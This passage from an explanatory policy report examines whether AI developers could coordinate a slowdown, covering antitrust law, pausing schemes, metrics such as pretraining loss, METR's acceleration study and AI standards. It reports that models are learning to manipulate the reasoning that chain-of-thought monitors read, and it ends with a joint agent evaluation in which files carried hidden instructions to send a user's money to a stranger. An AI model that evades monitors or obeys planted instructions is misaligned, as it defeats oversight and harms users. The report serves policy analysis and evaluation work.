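Amodei and OpenAI also proposed limits that would favor different developers. In September Amodei wrote of limiting the *rate* of progress, which would keep the leader ahead if every developer were allowed to improve by the same amount each year. OpenAI proposed limits on the *level* of capability, so a leader that reached one would have to wait until it could demonstrate safeguards, while its rivals caught up. Critics and independent testers mostly considered Anthropic the leader in the fall. There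 is no evidence that either company chose its proposal for its competitive effect, but each would have had to consider that effect before accepting the other's proposal.

Investors gave AI companies a reason to keep going. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and Basu reports that its leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI postponed its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which is some evidence that commercial pressure was not decisive. But it was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so postponing the listing did not mean going without new money. Managers who wanted to slow down would still have had to explain to investors why a rival might overtake them.

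No Chinese developer was among the four companies that agreed in September, and Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap with American ones, according to Axios. The American industry was also openly divided within days of Amodei's essay, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). A pact among four companies would still have slowed the most capable models for a while, but each member would have had to judge how long the pact could last before an outsider caught up.

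The US government could have supplied the missing rule, and it had shown that summer that it could delay models. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan. But officials made these decisions case by case, with few published rules. By September Trump opposed a general slowdown, so developers could not count on him to impose one on their rivals or to protect a voluntary one from the courts.

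Competition law was also an obstacle to a formal pact among rivals, but it can't fully explain why there was no joint slowdown. No law prevented a company from pausing alone, and companies may jointly ask Congress for regulation. Altman said that OpenAI could begin without an exemption.

### Why an agreement to slow down is legally risky

Rivals who agree to hold back their products resemble a cartel that restricts supply. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps. A court might treat a joint AI slowdown either way. If it found a violation, customers harmed by it could claim three times their losses.

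Good intentions are a weak defense against an antitrust charge. An American engineers' society once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the law does not allow rivals to defend an agreement on the ground that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who say they must stop racing because the race is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They would do better to argue that a common safety standard helps the market work by making AI products more trustworthy.

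EU law is even more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit or control "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The US government had brought a similar case in 1969, accusing American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. Both cases concerned technology that would have benefited the public, whereas AI developers would be holding back technology they consider dangerous. But the cases show that companies can break competition law by agreeing on the pace of research, even if they don't discuss prices.

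An agreement can be exempt from the EU ban on anticompetitive deals if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. Developers would have to persuade regulators that safer AI counts as progress even if it arrives later.

On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California over the companies' public statements of September 12. They argue, on behalf of subscribers nationwide, that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely through those statements, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, also says AI could "kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs may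 have trouble proving their case, because similar public statements are not necessarily an agreement and the companies have not visibly slowed down together. But the suit shows that companies risk being sued over even a vague joint call.

### What rivals may do, and the exemptions they want

Competitors have more freedom when they set standards. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a standard normally raises no concern if anyone may take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, access to the standard is on fair terms, and nobody is obliged to comply. The last condition is a problem for a slowdown, which would help only if the participants complied.

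Companies can also use standards to shut out rivals. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with people who voted to keep plastic conduit out of a fire-safety code. A jury found that they had broken antitrust law, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988. An AI standard that only the largest developers could meet would raise the same suspicion.

Companies can cooperate on safety testing more easily than on a slowdown. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings. Neither had to agree to delay a product. Such tests could show each company how safe its rival's models are, and the Anthropic clauses about matching rivals' safeguards depend on knowing this. But tests of released models reveal little about what a company is training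 in secret.

People have proposed several ways to reduce the legal risk. Amodei's "narrow waiver" would let rivals hold some safety conversations without the government having to take part, but they might still need separate permission to act on what they agreed. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but it was not yet law when the companies made their September calls. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown itself.

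Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption. The most common view was that existing law can handle legitimate cooperation, but guidance from antitrust agencies would help. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a plan, or ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an advisory opinion. One expert stressed that the agencies would have to reply promptly. Another preferred guidance to legislation because agencies can withdraw guidance when technology changes, while Congress might leave an outdated law in place.

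Such a letter would not protect companies from private lawsuits like the one in California. The agency would also need a specific plan to review, and the companies did not have one.

### Four ways to pause together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described a more specific plan in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under this plan, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They study the danger, add safeguards, and resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett consider four versions of the plan and identify antitrust law as a serious obstacle. The legal risks in the table follow from the rules described above.

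| Version | What makes developers pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure on each company | Low if each really decides alone |
| Pausing agreement | A promise they make to one another in advance | High, because rivals explicitly agree to hold back |
| Shared auditor | A failed test by an auditor who examines everyone's models | Still considerable, because rivals have agreed to obey the same auditor |
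| Legal requirement | A law that requires testing and pausing | Low, because companies are obeying the government |

The scheme reduces the penalty for honestly reporting a danger. A developer that finds a danger and pauses alone falls behind, so its employees are under pressure to conclude that the danger isn't there, as Karnofsky said they were at Anthropic. If everyone has to pause, the developer that reports the danger doesn't fall behind. But its rivals have a new reason to dispute the finding, since another developer's model would be forcing them to stop.

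In July and September OpenAI did what a company whose model fails should do under the scheme, but no arrangement required the others to follow. Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Under the second version, he could have pointed to a promise. The July incident also shows a practical weakness in the scheme. A developer can't warn its rivals until someone notices the danger, and OpenAI took days to realize that its own models were responsible.

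The legal requirement is the safest version for the companies and the hardest to obtain. Amodei's five principles come closest to it, and much of what they require would need Congress to pass a law and the president to sign it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likens the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a full day to say hello.

### The case against moving in lockstep

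Critics suspect that the largest companies are asking for an antitrust exemption to protect themselves. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging". FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

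Whether a slowdown would protect incumbents depends on its terms. A ceiling on capability restrains the leaders and lets smaller companies catch up, while a limit on the rate of progress would keep the leaders in front. Audits and evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its budget, unless the rules apply only to the most capable models. The critics therefore have a stronger case against a broad exemption that lets the leaders write the terms in private than against slowing down itself.

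Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. He is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because governments require them to. Karpf expects that evaluators paid a fifth of what their neighbors at Anthropic earn will eventually apply for jobs there. If the company's backers matched those salaries, the evaluators would not be independent. He thinks they would end up like the auditors at Arthur Andersen, who failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

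Amodei had already asked governments to require evaluators at other companies, and in November he included them in his proposed law. This answers part of Karpf's objection, provided the law also specifies who pays the evaluators and prevents companies from dismissing them. Until such a law is in force, Anthropic can end the arrangement, and a rival has limited reason to rely on the evaluators' reports.

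Others fear that the United States would lose ground to China. Amodei replies that democratic countries can slow down without giving up their lead if they also keep advanced chips from China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions. Amodei's reply depends on the size of that advantage. He thinks an extra year or two would make a great difference to safety. If Chinese developers are less than a year behind and don't slow down, the United States can't take that much time and stay ahead. It would have to settle for a shorter delay, slow China down as well or accept a smaller lead. Amodei recognizes this in his third step, but he expects that step to be among the hardest to achieve.

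Another objection is that developers who act together could all make the same mistake. Suppose that three developers' models share a hidden flaw, and that any test has an 80% chance of finding it. If all three rely on one common test, they have a 20% chance of all missing the flaw. If they use independent tests, that chance falls to 0.8%, but the chance that at least one misses it is 49%, which is worse than 20% if a single dangerous release is enough for a catastrophe. The best arrangement would be for the developers to test independently and for all three to stop if any one of them finds the flaw. Coordinated pausing can work this way, though the version with a shared auditor gives up some of the independence. The risk of a shared mistake is a good argument against relying on a single method of making AI safe, but a weaker argument against a common limit on speed.

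The companies have also been asking for a slowdown that each could carry out on its own. Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading developers could, in theory, slow down at any time. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock listing. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's strategy of leading by example encourages others to copy its safety practices but also to race toward superintelligence.

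The companies usually reply that a company that slows down alone gives up its position and makes the world little safer. Gan's model supports this only in part, and OpenAI's two pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a time and stay in the race. The reply is weakest against a conditional promise, in which a company agrees to stop at a stated limit if named rivals do the same. The company would lose nothing if the rivals refused, and its willingness to make the promise would show whether it wanted a joint slowdown or preferred to race.

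Even this could be legally risky. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a public call with investors to offer a competitor a truce in their price war. The FTC treated the offer as unlawful whether or not the competitor accepted it. A developer could reduce the risk by addressing its promise to the government, stating what law it would support and what limit it would accept under that law. Amodei's November essay partly does this, but it gives no figure for the limit.

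## What would a shared limit measure?

Rivals can't accept a limit until they agree on what it limits. Each party must be able to observe the others' scores on the chosen measure. No developer should be able to improve its score while its AI becomes more dangerous, because then everyone could comply without anyone being safer. A measure that has worked well in research may fail once a limit depends on it, because developers usually try to raise their scores and would then have reason to lower them.

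The quantity must also follow the danger closely enough to be worth limiting. The table compares four candidates.

| Quantity | Can rivals check it? | How could a developer get around it? | How closely does it follow danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More easily than the others | Train more efficiently | Loosely |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Only with access to the model | Test weakly | Most directly, for the dangers tested |
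| Share of AI research done by AI | Only from inside the company | Define the work favorably | Closely, for recursive self-improvement |
| Pretraining loss | Only with access to the model and a common text | Change the scoring, or improve the model after pretraining | Well over many years, poorly between individual models |

### Compute and tests for dangerous abilities

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model. It requires large data centers, which are hard to hide, and Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

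A fixed cap on compute would loosen over time because developers keep finding ways to train better models on the same chips. If efficiency doubled every year, the cap would allow eight times as much effective training after three years as it did at first.

Developers have also changed how they use compute. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI increased pretraining by a factor of 1,000,000 between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Much progress since then has come from reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulation could become more complex once capabilities no longer depend only on scaling up pretraining. A cap would have to count the compute used for RL,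 experiments and letting a finished model reason longer.

Tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen or break into a network measure danger more directly, but someone has to interpret the results, and two parties with access to the same private data can still disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a joint pause had depended on that threshold, Anthropic and METR could have disagreed about whether the pause had begun.

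### Turning predictions into a number

Pretraining loss requires less judgment, because it is a calculation. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Loss measures how badly, on average, the model predicted the actual tokens.

*understanding perplexity in language model evaluation* works through an example with three probabilities. Suppose a model gave each word in "the dog barks" a probability before reading it, and these were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Without their minus signs, the natural logarithms of these numbers are 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61. Their average, 1.17, is the loss. Perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, or 3.2. The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among three words each time.

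A better model might have given the same words probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Its loss would be 0.71 and its perplexity 2.0. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Either number can be calculated from the other, so a limit could use either.

### OpenAI's curve and its proposed limits

On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that loss serve as a basis for shared safety standards. He argues that most AI methods use the intelligence that comes from one fairly simple process, training a system to predict a very large body of text. Progress at prediction, which loss measures, should therefore show where AI is heading. He also published OpenAI's figures, although they show competitors more clearly where the company stands.

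The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once loss reached about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

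*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

Pachocki's plan has three parts, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes it:

1. Developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements".
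2. They promise not to pass a limit until they understand their models' behavior better and have better tools for monitoring it.
3. They agree on common ways to test models and to check one another's safety claims.

Each limit would thus have its own monitoring milestone. Like Altman and Brockman, Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

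He had explained in September, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), that those monitors need a successor because OpenAI can rely on them less and less. He gives three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. And better pretraining makes them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

The last of these is a good argument for limiting loss in particular. When a model improves by reasoning at greater length in writing, a monitor can at least read that reasoning. Improvements from pretraining may leave nothing to read, so a limit on loss would restrain the kind of progress that is hardest to monitor.

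### What loss leaves out

In his reply of December 4, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss does not depend on RL. Kaplan compares it with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes as many benchmarks combined into a single scale. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists these figures from his reply:

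| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because of what OpenAI did after pretraining. Epoch AI's own index rises by about 16.6 points a year at the frontier, so if the two indexes have similar scales, the gap equals nearly a year of progress. Loss can also rank models in the wrong order. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

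Anthropic's models follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released in those years.

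Ivanov estimated how much progress a cap on loss would allow in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, which compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. On these figures, AI would improve at about 52% of its usual speed under a cap (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Progress under a real cap would probably be faster, because developers would move staff and chips to methods the cap didn't restrict. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading companies' closed models.

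Halving the pace could still help a great deal if it let safety research keep up, which is what pacing requires in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Gaming the number, and a riskier route

The second drawback Kaplan raises is that developers can manipulate loss, for example by changing how they arrange training or format the test. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model gives the letter Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. An inspector would notice that trick, but a developer might find subtler ways to make a model predict slightly worse without making it less useful.

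The third drawback is that a cap would push developers to get more out of RL, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. One reason to take this seriously is Pachocki's claim, in his September essay, that a model with well-behaved thoughts can learn to bend those thoughts to reach its goal if it gets enough training on very hard objectives. According to the reply, as reported in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), developers could also use the time under a cap to look for better ways to train. Capability might then jump when the limit rose.

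RL is an inefficient substitute, though. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that RL reduces the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Kaplan's objection is therefore strong against a limit on loss alone. Pachocki also asked for limits based on "other measurements", so the two companies disagree more about how much loss should count than about the principle.

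Kaplan wants to track overall capability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also supports embedded evaluators.

### Two curves on different scales

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code. Some code is easier to predict than other code, so a loss of 0.80 at one company could reflect a stronger or weaker model than 0.80 at the other. Kaplan says only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. A common limit of, say, 0.75 would currently allow stronger models at one company than at the other.

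A model's average loss per token also depends on how it divides text into tokens. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* notes that changing the vocabulary alone can lower perplexity. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 12. If one divides the passage into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their average losses are 1.2 and 0.8.

Both problems have technical solutions. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes the advantage of smaller tokens, and an outsider could choose one secret text for everybody. Ivanov adjusted for the open-weight models' different tokens and used only text newer than their training data. His main result was nearly the same whether he used code, web pages or a mixture of other texts. This partly answers the researcher Toby Ord, who suspects that OpenAI's curve became steeper because newer models train more on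 code.

Measuring every model's loss on the same text would make the losses comparable, but negotiators still would not know which loss is dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, said of OpenAI's curve that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on it. Because OpenAI has trained models with a loss of about 0.76, it knows that they solve open problems. Negotiators who chose 0.70 as the next limit would be guessing what a model with that loss could do.

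### How much of the research AI does

A measure of AI's role in research would address recursive self-improvement more directly. Anthropic published three measures of the pace of development five days after Amodei's September essay, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*:

- **AI-led research.** How much of Anthropic's AI research does AI perform? The company wants to notice any shift from AI that collaborates with people to AI that makes the important decisions, such as which direction research should take.
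- **Oversight.** How well can people watch and interrupt what AI agents do on Anthropic's systems?
- **Compute allocation.** Which kinds of work does the company use its computing power for?

Anthropic gave a snapshot of its own figures, described its methods so that other developers could copy them, and said outside evaluators would monitor such measures. An agreement could use these measures to limit the amount of AI-led research and to require developers to demonstrate the quality of their oversight before they raise the limit.

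The share of research done by AI does not show how fast the research is going. If AI did 80% of a team's work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the team would work five times as fast. If AI took as long to do that 80% as people had, the team would work no faster. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by June, which is consistent with either case or anything in between.

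Asking the researchers doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a staff survey about how they used its models. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey gave little evidence about overall risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited earlier research showing that people answer such surveys poorly.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

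METR then tried to measure the acceleration itself. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

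METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main estimate from Anthropic's capability index was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. If developers had agreed to stay below 1.5 times the earlier pace, Anthropic could have been well under the limit or far over it, depending on the analyst's choices.

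METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was confident that growth in training compute had not caused it. A limit on training compute would therefore have tracked this acceleration poorly.

The acceleration has at least one other possible explanation. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's report, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's began to do so only in late 2025. Perhaps large-scale RL had the same effect at both companies but reached Anthropic later. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

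Readers can't judge between these explanations from the evidence METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, in order to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing.

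Because of the redactions, others have to rely on METR's judgment instead of examining the evidence themselves. A rival that trusts METR learns that Anthropic has probably sped up a lot, but a skeptical rival can't repeat the analysis, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, because details that prove how a company got faster may also show its competitors how to do it. Any measure of research speed will run into this problem.

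The testimony is still useful because METR was free to contradict its host, Anthropic, and did. Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version, calling it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and said publicly that the August report understated the acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the previous pace of progress, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 could determine whether a promise applied.

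### Could rivals sign any of these?

Pretraining loss comes closest to a number that rivals could write into an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic both track it already, and each has published its curve. They would still have to agree on a common text to measure it on, the level at which to set the limit, and who runs the test. An outside evaluator could probably choose the text and run the test if the companies gave it access. The monitoring milestone is less ready because Pachocki describes a kind of tool but not the score it must reach.

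Compute is easier to check but is a weaker indicator of capability than tests for dangerous abilities. A shared limit based on those tests would require companies to give up setting their own thresholds. The share of research done by AI is the furthest from being usable, since even an evaluator with months of access produced too wide a range to set a limit.

Developers could set limits on several measures and stop when a model passed any one of them. With the figures in Kaplan's table, a rule that stopped any model with a loss below 0.89 or an index score above 140 would have applied to GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, while a limit on loss alone would have applied only to GPT-4.5. A developer that moved its effort from pretraining to RL would still reach the second limit. However, rivals would have to negotiate two levels and could dispute either test.

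Developers may not have long to negotiate. At the pace Cotra and Denain estimate for most of 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models falls by 0.05 in about four months, an improvement that took more than two years at the earlier pace. If developers set the first limit only slightly below the loss of today's best models, one developer could reach it before they all agree on how to measure it.

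## Can technical standards and common rules turn agreement into practice?

A shared limit would need agreed rules for testing, which standards bodies write for many industries. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) made an early case for applying standards to AI, calling them "an institution for coordination".

### How a standard coordinates

If AI developers follow a published standard, each knows roughly what its rivals are doing without having to inspect them. Auditors can check every company against the same document, which is easier than studying each company's private rules. Governments, customers and insurers can also refuse to deal with companies that don't comply.

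Such refusals can change developers' incentives. In the first prisoner's dilemma above, racing earns a developer one point more than restraint, whatever its rival does. If a developer that broke the standard lost contracts or insurance worth more than one point, restraint would always be the better choice, and neither developer would have to trust the other.

Cihon lists several sources of this pressure. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. The US Defense Department writes standards into its software contracts. Complying with standards can also lower a company's insurance premiums and protect it in lawsuits.

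Some standards need no enforcement. A phone that could call only phones of the same model would be nearly useless, so manufacturers gain by adopting a common format. Cihon calls these network standards and contrasts them with enforced standards, such as pollution limits, which each factory would like to ignore while the others comply. AI needs both kinds. A shared format for safety tests saves every developer work, but each developer would like to avoid a costly safeguard or a rule to stop training.

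Enforced standards can still spread widely. ISO 14001, an environmental management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), requires regular audits, unlike the chemical industry's Responsible Care code in the years that King and Lenox studied. Certification can cost more than $100,000 per facility, yet there were over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017. Cihon concedes that the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems.

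He expects enforced standards to be hardest to establish for basic research because it is far removed from what customers buy. The WTO rules don't cover it either, since they apply only to products and related processes. A joint slowdown would face the same difficulty because it would restrict what developers train before they have anything to sell.

### Formal standards

In December 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international management standard for AI. It describes how an organization should assign responsibility for its AI, assess risks, keep records and correct mistakes, and outside auditors can certify compliance. Anthropic received certification in January 2025. The standard sets no level of capability or risk at which a company must stop, so two certified developers can race each other without breaching it.

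The EU's AI Act gives standards more force. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, once the Commission has approved a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirements. A presentation from the Council of the EU says the Commission first asked for these standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025 that it later moved to August 2026. Adam Leon Smith blames the delay on the scope of the task, the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and requirements that no existing international standard covered.

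In October 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided that some drafts could skip the final vote if the earlier consultation went well. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "an exceptional and temporary measure". The first standard, on quality management, took legal effect on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. That was 41 months after the Commission's request.

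By then, lawmakers had postponed the duties that the standard was supposed to support. These duties apply to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, moved most of them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in certain regulated products, the duties now start on August 2, 2028, a year later than before. The European Union cited the late standards as one reason for the delay.

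The postponed duties have little to do with how fast developers train frontier models, but the delay shows a risk of using this method for any future limit on AI. If a law relies on experts to fill in the details, companies may not know how to comply until the experts agree, and lawmakers may suspend the law in the meantime.

### Codes and laws for frontier developers

The EU did not postpone its rules for developers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them against new models since August 2026 and can enforce them against older ones from August 2027, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Thirteen independent experts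 wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

The code's chapter on safety and security covers only the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to:

- write a safety framework and keep to it;
- assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control;
- send the AI Office a report on each model before release;
- report serious incidents;
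- proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

The last promise could require a company to stop, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, as under the Seoul commitments.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported, and none of the major Chinese developers is on the list. Companies that refuse still have to obey the law. Signatories get less paperwork and more predictable enforcement, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), but these modest benefits were not enough to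 persuade Meta.

In the United States, three states have passed similar laws:

| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Not required |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | July 2026 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 | Every year |

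SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and requires reports on critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It also protects whistleblowers. Each framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. A new standard could therefore influence developers without a new law, although they only have to describe their approach.

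SB 53 also lets California fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. But the developer can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

The three laws are similar enough to amount to "a de facto national compliance standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They give each developer some assurance that its American rivals must also publish their safety plans and report accidents. None of the laws limits how fast a company may develop AI. In September, their sponsors asked developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, *A Joint Statement of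 State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

### Working together on tests

Technical cooperation requires less of rivals. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum can't order anyone to slow down, but in March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. This cooperation resembles a network standard because each member gains by hearing about attacks that might hit it next.

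Governments have a similar body, a network of AI institutes founded in November 2024. Its members are the EU and nine countries, including the United States but not China. In December 2025 the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science" and confirmed a change in its mandate, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

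The network has published three joint tests. The third, in July 2025, examined AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe how it worked:

1. The institutes assembled 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Some requests were openly malicious. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file with hidden instructions, for example to send the user's money to a stranger.
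2. They translated the tasks and the simulated tools from English into eight other languages.
3. Singapore's institute ran two models, A and B, on every task.
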